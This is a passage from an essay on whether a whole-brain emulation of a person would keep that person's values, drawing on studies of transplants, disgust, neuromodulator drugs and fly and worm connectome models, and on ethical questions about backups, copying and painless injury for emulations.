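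Transplants can also change people in more ordinary ways. Patients take steroids, which can affect mood, and they have often spent months expecting to die. A woman who leaves her job after a heart transplant to spend more time with her children may have changed her priorities without getting any values from the new heart. An emulation that remembered the same illness and was given simulated versions of the same drugs could change in the same way.

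The majority in Vienna who noticed no change are more informative than the minority who did. Surgeons have to cut the nerves to the heart when they remove it, and these grow back only partly, over years. So for a long time the donor's heart sends the brain fewer signals than the old one did, yet most recipients still say they are the same person. Someone who thinks values depend on the body could reply that recipients need a living heart, though not necessarily their own. But patients have lived for months with a mechanical pump in place of the heart, and if this made them indifferent to their families, the people around them would probably have noticed.

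### A bitter drink

In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave students water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal tonic, and asked them to judge how wrong the behaviour was in six stories, including one where a man eats his dead dog and one where a politician takes bribes. On a scale from 0 to 100, students who drank the tonic gave an average rating of 78, compared with 62 for water and 60 for punch. If the result holds, a bitter taste can make behaviour seem much more wrong.

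The study analysed data from only 54 students. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated it with 1,137 people in eleven studies (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). People still found the tonic disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7, but their moral judgements averaged 71 after the tonic, 69 after water and 71 after punch. The original effect was largest among political conservatives, and the replications included too few of them to rule out a small effect in that group.

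Other researchers had tried to induce disgust with films, smells and dirty desks. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. At that size, disgust explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgements. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, and it fell to −0.01 overall when Landy and Goodwin corrected for the apparent tendency of journals to print positive results.

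Something other than disgust might have caused part of even an effect of 0.11. Some experimenters induced disgust with a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet for his drugs. Viewers may feel sick and also disapprove of the addict, and that disapproval could carry over to the next story. A student who has to sit at a filthy desk may also be annoyed with the experimenter.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, analyzed a larger set of studies and reached the opposite conclusion. They report an overall effect of 0.40 (on a measure nearly the same as d), and 0.30 for the 61 studies that measured passing disgust rather than a person's general sensitivity to it. But they searched only for published, peer-reviewed work, which Landy and Goodwin had found to give larger effects. They included Eskine's experiment but not the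 replication with twenty times as many people. They found little sign of publication bias, but their tests check for odd patterns among published results and can miss unpublished studies.

The results of several large experiments are consistent with Landy and Goodwin's. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports no direct effect of disgust among 1,412 people, and no greater effect on those especially sensitive to their own bodies. If bodily feelings were an important part of moral judgement, one would expect those people to be the most affected. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch found no effect of disgust on how ethically 1,239 people behaved.

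The newest experiments are small and hard to interpret. Li and colleagues had 36 adults judge the same stories in three sessions, two weeks apart. A fishy smell made them condemn cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more severely than a strawberry smell did. It did not affect their judgements of disgusting acts such as drinking urine, although a leading theory predicts the largest effect there. *Taste priming shapes online moral judgment* (2025) found no significant difference overall in moral judgements between bitter, sweet and tasteless drinks (p = 0.08). Differences appeared only when the researchers divided the drinks into seven groups by kind and strength.

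If disgust has a small effect, it changes single judgements rather than the person's values. Someone who rates the wrongness of bribery at 71 after a nasty drink and at 69 after water has not come to care more about honesty. An emulation that received the same taste signals should show the same effect, if there is one.

Disgust could still have something to do with values, despite these experiments. Landy and Goodwin note that researchers have two explanations for why disgust might make judgements harsher. People might treat the feeling as a sign that an act is serious, or the feeling might be part of disapproval itself. Ruth's disgust at a corrupt judge could be part of her disapproval even if a foul drink wouldn't make her disapprove more strongly. But she feels that disgust because of what she thinks of judges who take bribes, so an emulation with her opinions and a simulated stomach could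 presumably feel it too.

### Wearing another body

An emulation could look like anyone in its virtual world, and people in virtual reality behave differently when their virtual bodies look different. *The Proteus Effect* (Yee and Bailenson, 2007) reported that people with more attractive virtual bodies stood closer to a stranger and told the stranger more about themselves. When splitting money with someone else, people with taller virtual bodies bargained harder, and those with shorter ones were more willing to accept an unfair offer. Ratan and colleagues (2020) combined 46 studies of the Proteus effect and found that it was small to medium.

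A man who drives a harder bargain when he is tall probably wanted the money just as much when he was short. He has become more confident, or he is behaving as he thinks tall people behave. Real confidence could change his values if it lasted for years, but these experiments lasted minutes.

Studies of racial bias seem to come closer to values. Tabitha Peck and colleagues (2013) put 60 light-skinned women into virtual reality. Some of them looked down or into a mirror and saw a dark-skinned body that moved as they moved. Those women afterwards showed less bias on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair Black or white faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. In a study of 90 white people, Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016) found a similar reduction a week after participants had been given a Black virtual body.

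But the effect is unreliable. In an earlier experiment by Groom, Bailenson and Nass (2009), people who had a Black virtual body during a job interview showed more bias afterwards. Banakou and colleagues (2020) found that the result depended on the scene, and that having a Black virtual body did not reduce bias when the other people in it behaved unpleasantly.

A change in someone's score on this test also may not reflect a change in their values. Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of ways to change people's scores on tests of this kind. Many of the methods changed scores slightly, but the researchers found little evidence that this changed behaviour. A woman who pairs faces and words a fraction of a second faster may treat her neighbours as she did before. To show that her values had changed, researchers would need to find that she hired or befriended different people months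 later.

In all these experiments, the participants' real bodies stayed the same and only what they saw and felt changed, so the effects must have come from how their bodies seemed to them. An emulation that saw the same virtual body should react the same way as a person wearing a headset. If the operators made Ruth's emulation six inches taller, it might argue more over the ten units of money, even if it loved Nell just as much.

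### Serotonin, dopamine and other people's pain

Chemicals that act directly on the brain have clearer effects. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked healthy volunteers how much money they would want in return for mildly painful electric shocks, adjusted to each person's pain threshold. Each volunteer made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The volunteer always got the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

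Crockett and colleagues described the choices with a formula. Suppose that one option offers Δm more money and Δs more shocks than the other. Leaving aside a term for people's dislike of losses, the value of switching to it is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here κ (kappa) measures how much a person minds causing harm. Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for money, while someone with a κ close to 1 will pay a great deal to prevent a single shock. A person has no preference between the options when ΔV is 0, which happens when the extra money per shock is κ/(1 − κ). If κ is a quarter, for instance, that amount is a third of a unit of money. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

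In one study, 89 people took either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. People on the placebo typically wanted more money to shock a stranger (44p per shock) than to shock themselves (35p). Citalopram raised these amounts to 73p and 60p. People on the drug gave the stranger about 35 fewer shocks over the whole experiment than people on the placebo did.

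In the other study, 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. Levodopa did not significantly change either price, but it shrank the gap between them, so people no longer clearly favoured the stranger over themselves. They gave the stranger about ten more shocks. This effect was weaker than citalopram's and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

Neither drug changed how much pain people could feel, and changes in mood did not explain the results. Slower button-pressing cannot explain citalopram's effect either, because in half the choices people had to press a button to reduce the number of shocks, and the drug made them more averse to harm in those choices too. Slower pressing was a possible explanation because, according to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013), people with reduced serotonin no longer hold back as they normally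 would when an action might bring punishment.

Citalopram increased people's concern about shocks to themselves as much as their concern about shocks to the stranger, so it seems to have made harm in general count for more, rather than making people kinder. The volunteers presumably cared about money and pain before and after taking it, and the drug changed how they weighed one against the other. A single dose wears off, and a tendency that lasts for an afternoon is not a value. If somebody took the drug for ten years and was more reluctant to hurt people throughout, it would be reasonable to say that their values had changed, but this experiment can't show whether that happens.

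The evidence for hormones is weaker. Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) reported that a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, made men more willing to trust a stranger with their money. The maximum amount was handed over by 45% of those given oxytocin and 21% of those given a placebo. Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect. This doesn't rule out lasting effects from hormones that act for months, as they do in pregnancy, rather than for an hour.

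Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide the strongest evidence that chemistry can change what someone pursues over a long period. Doctors often treat the disease with dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who had never had such problems begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010), a study of 3,090 patients, found at least one of these problems in 17% of those taking a dopamine agonist and 7% of those who were not. This can't prove that the drugs were responsible, because doctors may give them to different kinds of patients. But the problems often fade after patients stop taking the agonists, which makes the drugs the likely cause.

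Suppose a retired teacher on one of these drugs loses his savings on slot machines and thinks about gambling all day. If he is ashamed of it and begs his wife to hide the bank cards, he has a powerful impulse that conflicts with his values. If he stops minding, defends the gambling and would rather lose his wife than give it up, it is much harder to deny that he now values it for its own sake. Doctors have also described patients who took up painting with great passion during treatment. When someone is glad to have such a passion, it looks very much like a new final value.

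A simulated dose should affect an accurate emulation as a real one affects the patient, as with the cocaine in Byrnes's thread. This sensitivity would also make mistakes dangerous. If the engineers set the dopamine system wrongly, an emulation of a man who had always despised casinos could start gambling in them, even though it remembered despising them.

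## What has to be copied for the values to carry over?

Most existing brain models have no working dopamine system. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models still largely omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond without changing the wiring.

Engineers emulating Ruth would have to decide how much of her brain to copy. They could copy only which neurons connect to which, or also include each neuron's cell type, how her neuromodulators act, how her connections change with experience, and the signals her body sends to her brain. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from flies, worms and crabs. These animals have preferences, such as for sweet food over bitter, but "values" is probably too strong a word for those preferences.

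### How much the wiring explains

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a model of more than 127,000 very simple neurons. They adjusted only one number, which set how strongly every synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming were correct, so wiring alone explains a good deal about these behaviors.

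Researchers have since put such models into simulated bodies. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, simulated the wiring of one female and one male fly. When sugar touched the mouthparts, both models extended the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in every run. When Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections among broad classes of neuron, the cell that extends the proboscis went silent. Shuffling them only among neurons of the same type did not silence it. A fly's response to sugar seems to depend on which types of neuron connect to each other, and much less on which individual neurons do.

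If human brains are similar, a fairly crude copy of Ruth might keep the preferences that most people share, such as a taste for sweet things and perhaps a readiness to love one's children. But whatever makes Ruth love her daughter Nell in particular must lie in details that differ between Ruth and other mothers, so a copy that lacks those details might be ready to love a daughter without knowing who she is.

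Even in flies, the wiring leaves out a lot of what produces behavior. Neither of Muñoz Arias's models could walk on six legs or stay upright in flight without help from engineered controllers. Sugar under the feet makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it didn't in the models.

The clearest evidence comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

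The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues from findings like these that copying the wiring would not copy the mind. One of his arguments is that a drug can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections, so the wiring doesn't determine a person's state of mind. That is right, but sedating a mother doesn't change how much she loves her child. To show that wiring doesn't determine values either, we would need cases where the same wiring goes with different lasting preferences.

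### What kind of cell each neuron is

Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours depends largely on which chemical it releases. The electron microscopes that produce connectomes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, so software has to predict the chemical from the images.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept all of these predictions, including some they knew were wrong. Their model of a female fly has 172,433 neurons. In real flies, two of these neurons inhibit the mushroom body, the part of the brain where flies learn about smells, but the software predicted the wrong chemical for them, so in the model they excite it. Another class of cell caused a bigger error. In real flies, these cells pass on much of their excitation through electrical connections, which the connectome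 doesn't record, and the model treats their chemical synapses as if they were at full strength.

As a result, any odour activated about two thirds of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Two odours that stimulated entirely different receptors produced almost the same pattern of activity. The model fly still walked to 30 of 32 odour sources on average, but it could hardly have learned to like one smell and dislike another, because its brain barely distinguished them. If an emulation of Ruth had the same fault in the areas that recognise people, it might barely distinguish Nell from the postman and be equally fond of both.

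### Neuromodulators

Eve Marder has spent decades studying a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the muscles of a crab's stomach. When researchers bathe the cluster in different neuromodulators, it produces different rhythms, and a neuron can leave one rhythm and join another. In a 2013 review that Mandelbaum quotes, Marder and Cornelia Bargmann write that neuromodulators can switch an entire circuit on or off.

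Preferences can change in a similar way to a stomach rhythm. Hunger, for example, changes what flies will eat. In 2014 Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues found that starved flies respond to weaker sugar than well-fed flies do, and also tolerate more bitterness. One set of neuromodulators causes the change in sweet taste, and another causes the change in bitter taste. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that hungry flies also often choose cooler places, while fed flies prefer warmth. Flies presumably don't rewire their brains each time they get hungry, so the same wiring can support either preference.

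Hunger passes, and a starving man who eats food he would normally refuse hasn't changed his values. But the fly's case still matters, because the same value can produce very different reactions. Ruth's love for Nell leaves her relaxed while Nell sleeps and frantic when Nell is late home. Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline largely explain how one brain can react in such different ways. An emulation without them might be stuck in a single mood, with Ruth's opinions about Nell but without the alarm that would make her run into a road.

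Current models are a long way from including how chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin adjust neurons' activity. Shiu and colleagues treated cells that release either chemical as if they simply excited their neighbours. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounts for them. Drug studies in people suggest that these omissions matter, since a single dose of an antidepressant changed how much money volunteers wanted for hurting a stranger.

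Mandelbaum thinks neuromodulators are a problem for supporters of emulation. Emulation is attractive because it seems to let engineers copy a mind without understanding it, by copying its connections. If the chemistry matters as well, engineers will have to measure far more, in the worst case every molecule. And if feelings depend on biology itself, even a molecular model might feel nothing. Mandelbaum suspects that desire requires feeling, so an emulation without feelings might have no motivation and never do anything.

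He argues persuasively that an emulation would need a great deal of detail. This is a reason to expect human emulation to come later and cost more, but it isn't an objection to an emulation that includes the detail. His worry about motivation applies best to a copy of the wiring alone, which would lack the chemicals that motivate people to act. A complete functional duplicate would still act, even if it had no conscious experience.

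### Update rules

A brain's update rules are the processes by which experience changes its connections and responses. Some changes to a synapse last less than a second, others last for hours, and over days or weeks the brain forms new synapses and removes old ones.

Minnick and colleagues gave their simulated fly one such rule, in which a dopamine signal weakens certain synapses when the cells feeding them are active. Some of the neurons leading out of the mushroom body encourage the fly to approach an odour, and others encourage it to avoid the odour. The researchers call the balance between them the valence. Before training, the valence was 1.41, and all 20 simulated flies walked to the source of the odour. After the researchers repeatedly paired the odour with the simulated dopamine signal, the valence was −0.33, and none of the 20 flies reached the source.

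The training reduced the average strength of 8,377 connections from 0.513 to 0.138 millivolts, without adding or removing any neurons or connections. A map of which neurons connect to which would therefore be identical for a fly that seeks out the smell and a fly that avoids it, which is the kind of case Mandelbaum needed for the argument. Engineers would also have to know how strong each connection was. They can estimate this from the number of synapses, but Minnick and colleagues note that strength also depends on where those synapses are and how densely they are packed.

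The model also shows how an error in one layer can spoil another. Real flies learn to avoid a smell if something bad happens while they are smelling it. In the model, the dopamine signal taught avoidance almost as well with no odour present, because the mushroom body was active all the time. Cutting the output of the troublesome class of cells to 15% of its original strength made the model learn properly, and the dopamine signal alone then left all 20 simulated flies as attracted to the odour as before.

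An emulation of Ruth with a comparable fault could at first love everyone Ruth loves. But after a miserable day at work, it might like Nell less, even though Nell had nothing to do with that day.

Small errors in the speed of learning can also change behaviour. At one learning rate, the trained flies' valence was still 0.44 and they all approached the odour. When the researchers tripled the rate, the valence fell to −0.21 and every fly stayed away.

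For a person, the effects of a slightly wrong rule would probably be less obvious at first. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still talk and reason, so the way neurons pass signals from moment to moment seems fairly robust. Learning and emotion seem more delicate. Poor sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect them through molecular processes inside cells that existing models don't represent. An emulation of Ruth might therefore wake up and be obviously Ruth, with her jokes and memories. Over the following months it might become more irritable, slower to forgive, or indifferent to things she used to enjoy, as some people do when they take a drug for years.

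This is an argument by analogy, and the analogy can also be reassuring. Many people take antidepressants for years and go on loving their families. Update rules also differ among healthy people. A common variation in the COMT gene affects how the brain breaks down dopamine, and *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) cites evidence that it influences working memory. An engineering error no larger than this might give the emulation the temperament of Ruth's sister. But engineers could also introduce errors that have never occurred in a living brain, and nobody knows what those would do.

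Engineers could avoid the danger by leaving the update rules out. The emulation would then keep the values it started with, but it would soon lose track of any conversation, and it could never come to love a new grandchild. Finding the correct rules will be hard because the microscopes that show every synapse work only on dead, sliced tissue, so they can't show how a synapse changes over a week.

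### Noise and bias

In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), Corry Shores asked whether the brain's randomness might be too wild to emulate completely. A computer can produce random numbers, but they wouldn't reproduce the random events that would have happened in Ruth's brain.

For values, random errors are much less dangerous than a biased rule. Suppose that each day's learning moves some tendency of the emulation's, such as its patience with Nell, away from where it should be by a small amount e. If the errors are as likely to go one way as the other, most of them cancel out, and after n days the typical total is about

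e√n

If the rule is biased so that every error goes the same way, the total is

en

After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the random errors add up to roughly 100e and the biased ones to 10,000e. (This assumes that each day's error is independent of the others and that nothing corrects them along the way.)

Ruth would have faced random errors of this kind anyway, and some tendencies are very reliable despite noise. Minnick and colleagues gave each of their 20 flies different random inputs, and training still turned every fly against the odour. So Shores's worry is a weak reason to expect the emulation to stop loving Nell. Even a perfect copy would change as it lived, but a biased rule would make the copy change in ways that Ruth never would have.

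### Signals from the body

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body's chemistry to be relatively simple to model. This is plausible for the supply of hormones. A hormone in the blood reaches many parts of the brain at once, so a program could represent its level with a single changing number, whereas a human brain has trillions of synapses. Mandelbaum similarly thinks that anyone who could copy a whole brain would find it fairly easy to add senses, movement and some objects to interact with.

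But a hormone level has no effect on an emulation unless the model also specifies which neurons respond to the hormone and how it alters what they learn. Current models lack this kind of detail about the brain. So Sandberg and Bostrom could be right that a simulated body is easy to build, and the brain's response to it could still be one of the hardest parts to model.

The engineers would also need a complete list of signals, and some are easy to overlook. After a female fly mates, proteins in the male's seminal fluid make her refuse other males for a while. Someone who modelled only the chemicals a female's own body produces would miss this change.

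The muscles may matter less. Muñoz Arias replaced the muscles of the two simulated flies with motors, springs and other devices, in 20 arrangements for each fly. A reflex that resists a push on the leg survived in 39 of the 40 cases. In a separate test, where an engineered controller moved the legs, changing the devices changed how fast the fly walked and how much energy it used. A reflex is much simpler than a value, but its survival supports the idea that a nervous system's dispositions can survive a large change in the body.

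### How could anyone check?

Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, propose two kinds of test. Some would compare the emulated network's activity with a brain's, for example how often its neurons fire and how closely they fire together. Others would give the emulation standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding, along with questions about private memories. The aim is to match the original, not to get a high score, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia.

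They regard even a large set of such tests as "necessary, but not sufficient". They also expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading because it is such an enormous change, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately, before its new life has had much effect.

Early tests can find errors in what the engineers copied, but errors in the update rules might take months to show. By then, nobody could easily tell whether Ruth's emulation had grown cold because of a faulty rule or because of what had happened to it. If the scan had destroyed Ruth's brain, as current methods would, nobody could compare the emulation with her either. Engineers could reduce the problem by running several versions of the emulation through the same months with slightly different rules. If every version stayed fond of Nell, the exact rule would matter less. Engineers could also test the rules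 on animals first, as Minnick and colleagues did when they checked whether their fly learned without an odour.

Tests of behaviour can also lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a model. Minnick and colleagues openly say that they steered their fly with a rule they had written, not with its wiring. The rule turned the fly towards or away from the stronger smell, depending on the valence. The fly's success still seemed to depend on the wiring, because it reached only about 6 of the 32 odour sources when the wiring was shuffled, instead of 30. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the model and compared how the fly performed when it used the network's own valence and when the valence was fixed at +1. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

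| Network | Valence from the network | Valence fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body cells removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

When the valence was fixed, a fly with scrambled wiring found food as well as one with real wiring. The network had determined only whether the fly liked the smell, and how much. That is arguably the part most relevant to values, but nobody could have discovered the network's role by watching the fly walk.

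A trained connection between brain and body can hide even more. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on a worm's connectome that controls a simulated fly's body. According to Minnick and colleagues, its builders trained the part that converts the worm's signals into leg movements, using real flies as the model to imitate, and the simulated body walked like a fly. An emulated person might need something similar to speak. If engineers used a language model to turn rough brain signals into fluent sentences, a charming conversation about Nell might come mostly from the language model.

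Talking like the original person would not show that an emulation had the same values. An interviewer at their friend's wedding would have heard Martin and Paul make the same promise of loyalty, but people are often wrong about what they would do when a choice requires a sacrifice.

There are also too many possible situations to ask about. Suppose that an emulation of Paul would choose differently from him in one situation out of a thousand. If testers pick n situations at random, and the emulation always answers truthfully, the chance that they find no difference is

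(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

After 1,000 questions, this is still about 37%. The testers would probably do worse in practice, because the differences may lie in rare and extreme situations that nobody thinks to ask about.

Some tests would be more informative. Paul could leave a record of choices that required him to give something up, and testers could offer the emulation similar choices with real consequences. They could also alter the simulated brain and see whether the emulation reacted as people do. If a simulated antidepressant had no effect on how it weighed money against a stranger's pain, its serotonin system would probably be wrong, even if it sounded just like Paul.

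### Copies that learn by imitation

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed approximating an upload by training an AI system to imitate a particular person. This would avoid the brain scan and the difficulties with synapses and neuropeptides. The system could be trained on much more than a diary, including years of records of what the person said, bought, read and did.

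The training would reward the system for matching the recorded behaviour, so it could not directly distinguish between two sets of values that would have produced the same recordings. Suppose that engineers record Paul's whole life, and no newspaper ever offers to buy his friend's secrets. The recordings would not show whether Paul would have sold them, so the system would have to guess, perhaps from how people who resemble Paul tend to behave. The guess might well be right, because a man who returns lost wallets and visits his friend in hospital is less likely than most to sell that friend's secrets.

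Work on flies gives some idea of how much behaviour reveals about the brain. Cowley and colleagues (2024), whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, recorded 459 pairs of flies during courtship. In each experiment they silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male. They then trained an artificial network to predict the male's behaviour, switching off the unit that matched the silenced neurons. After training, the activity of the network's units had a 35% correlation with recordings from real neurons. That is impressive for a network trained only on behaviour, but it is far from a copy of a fly's brain, even though the researchers had silenced neurons in ways that nobody could try on Paul.

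Training on brain recordings would help, but it needs a great deal of data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the neural activity of 284 worms and could predict that activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Paul has some 86 billion neurons, and data on his particular brain can come only from him.

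An imitation would also have to change as Paul would. If its makers let it learn from new experience, their training method would determine how it changed, unless it had also learned to imitate the way Paul changes. Recordings of his past contain some evidence of how he changes, such as how long he stayed angry after a quarrel or how fatherhood affected him, but none of how he would respond to learning that he was a computer program.

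## If the emulation reaches different moral verdicts, have its values changed?

Suppose Ruth's emulation has been running for a year, and testers ask them both whether it is wrong to kill someone who wants to live. Both say yes. The testers then ask about destroying an emulation that saved a complete backup an hour ago. Ruth, who imagines the victim gone for good, calls it murder. The emulation has seen friends come back from backups, and compares it to making someone forget the past hour. Testers who expect matching answers will conclude that the emulation's values have changed.

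The emulation's values may not have changed, even if its verdicts have. A moral principle is a general view about how people ought to act, and a verdict is what someone concludes by applying principles to the facts of a case. A doctor who wants all her patients to recover will give penicillin to one and refuse it to another who is allergic. An emulation faces facts that no human has had to deal with, so even a perfect copy should sometimes reach verdicts that the original never has.

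### Cohen on facts and principles

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that every principle that depends on facts also depends on a principle that doesn't. He defined a principle as a general directive about what people ought to do, and a fact as any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle.

Johannsen explains one of Cohen's examples in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*. Someone believes that people should keep their promises, because the people they made promises to could not otherwise pursue their projects. This fact doesn't support the principle by itself, since a person who didn't care about other people's projects could accept it and still break promises. Anyone who treats the fact as a reason to keep promises must also believe something like "people should help others pursue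 their projects". If that belief also depends on a fact, they must hold a third principle that explains why that fact matters.

Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, quotes the three premises of Cohen's general argument. The first is that when a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does. The second is that this explanation involves a more basic principle, which the person would still hold if the fact were false. The third is that the series of explanations ends, so the most basic principles don't depend on facts. Cohen thought this was true of anyone who clearly understands what they believe and why, even if their principles are mistaken.

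If Cohen is right, a strange new life could change many of Ruth's verdicts and everyday rules without giving her any reason to change her most basic principles. Those principles could still change through other causes, such as a fault in the emulation's update rules.

Critics have attacked several steps of the argument. Ypi argues in *FACTS, PRINCIPLES AND THE THIRD MAN* that defending such principles leads to an infinite regress. Mandle (2009) objects in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* that our most secure moral judgements are about people like us in circumstances like ours, and that we justify general principles partly by checking them against those judgements. Tom Hurka replied that checking principles against judgements is how we discover them, which is different from what explains them. We discover the law of gravity by watching things fall, but the law explains why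 they fall.

Another objection matters more for emulations. *How Insensitive* argues that it is trivial to turn "fact F supports principle P" into "if F, then P". The new principle no longer depends on the fact, but it doesn't explain anything. If we allowed this move, nobody's values could ever change. If Paul's emulation started selling his friend's secrets, its makers could claim that Paul had always believed "keep your friends' secrets unless you run on a computer", and that only the facts were new.

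Cohen's first premise, that there must be an explanation of why a fact matters, suggests an answer. For someone who thinks killing is wrong because it destroys something irreplaceable, it matters whether the victim has a backup. But the fact that an emulation runs on a computer doesn't explain why it would be all right for it to betray a friend. So when an emulation reaches a new verdict, we should ask whether a principle it shared with the original explains why the new fact makes a difference.

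### Destroying someone who has a backup

Ruth may never have asked why killing is wrong, because for humans the reasons nearly always apply together. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, separated some of them in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Death may involve suffering, and it irreversibly ends someone's experience and identity. If somebody destroys an emulation and then restores it from a backup, it loses only its memories since that backup. Sandberg calls this a "partial death" and thinks it seems less bad.

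In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson starts from the principle that it is wrong to irreversibly destroy knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps one's own. He considers the destruction worse when the thing took longer to create and is harder to replace. He concludes that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, while deleting a copy that someone can restore seems at worst like property damage.

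Ruth and her emulation share the principle that it is wrong to destroy a person irreversibly. A backup makes the destruction reversible, so the emulation concludes that destroying an emulation with a recent backup is much less serious than murder. But calling it "property damage" goes too far, since losing information was never Ruth's only objection to killing. If someone deletes her emulation while it begs them to stop, that is worse than scratching a car, even if the emulation wakes the next morning with no memory of it.

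The age of the backup matters too. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and returns from a five-month-old backup, so she has to retake her knitting course. If her last backup had been made when she was five, her friends would have lost nearly everything they knew of her. Testers could therefore ask Ruth's emulation whether destruction is worse when the backup is older. If it says yes, it still cares about what the victim loses, because the backup's age would make no difference to an emulation that had stopped minding about killing.

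Ruth might deny that anyone comes back. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* describes a disagreement of this kind among supporters of emulation.

Some writers cited in this 2025 survey believe that each running copy immediately becomes a separate person, so deleting it kills that person. Others think identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a copy may be permissible as long as the memories survive. If Ruth holds the first view and her emulation has come to hold the second, they still agree about the ethics of killing but disagree about whether deleting a copy kills anyone. No experiment could settle this disagreement, but it isn't about a principle in Cohen's sense, because neither view of identity is a claim about what anyone should do.

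Sandberg expects the same verdict where the facts are the same. A flawed scan could produce a brain-damaged emulation with no realistic chance of a cure. Sandberg writes in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human in that condition, it is wrong to do it to the emulation.

### Copying someone without asking

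Suppose a hospital technician secretly takes home a copy of Ruth's brain scan, before anyone can run a scan as an emulation. Ruth would be angry about the breach of privacy, but she wouldn't call it kidnapping. If a technician took home a copy of her emulation, the emulation might call it kidnapping.

Both believe that nobody should take control of another person's life without their consent. The facts have changed, because somebody can now run the stolen file, and whoever does so has a captive who remembers Nell and can't leave. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list involuntary copying, imprisonment and murder among the things that could happen unseen inside a computer, and say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also point out that someone with an exact copy could experiment on it to find its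 psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy.

The emulation is stricter than Ruth about copying but more lenient about destruction. This is some evidence that its principles are intact, because if a year in a computer had made it callous, we would expect it to be more lenient about both.

The same principle can also permit copying without consent. If the emulation's hardware were failing and there was no time to ask, an engineer could make an emergency backup, just as a surgeon can operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency.

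An emulation may come to give consent less weight. Ruth probably thinks a dull job is acceptable if the worker freely agreed to it. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant digital mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Every copy would remember agreeing, because the memory was copied too. An emulation that wanted to restrict such agreements could still share Ruth's concern for workers, while recognizing that one person's consent now affects thousands of lives.

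### Hurting a body that mends at once

A broken leg gives Ruth pain and months of difficulty walking. An emulation's operators could mend a virtual leg instantly, and perhaps prevent the pain as well. Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that "virtual painkillers" could work better than real ones, because engineers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

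Ruth and her emulation both think it is wrong to make people suffer or do them lasting harm. But the emulation may judge that breaking someone's leg is no worse than knocking over their sandcastle if the injury neither hurts nor lasts and everyone has agreed to a rough game.

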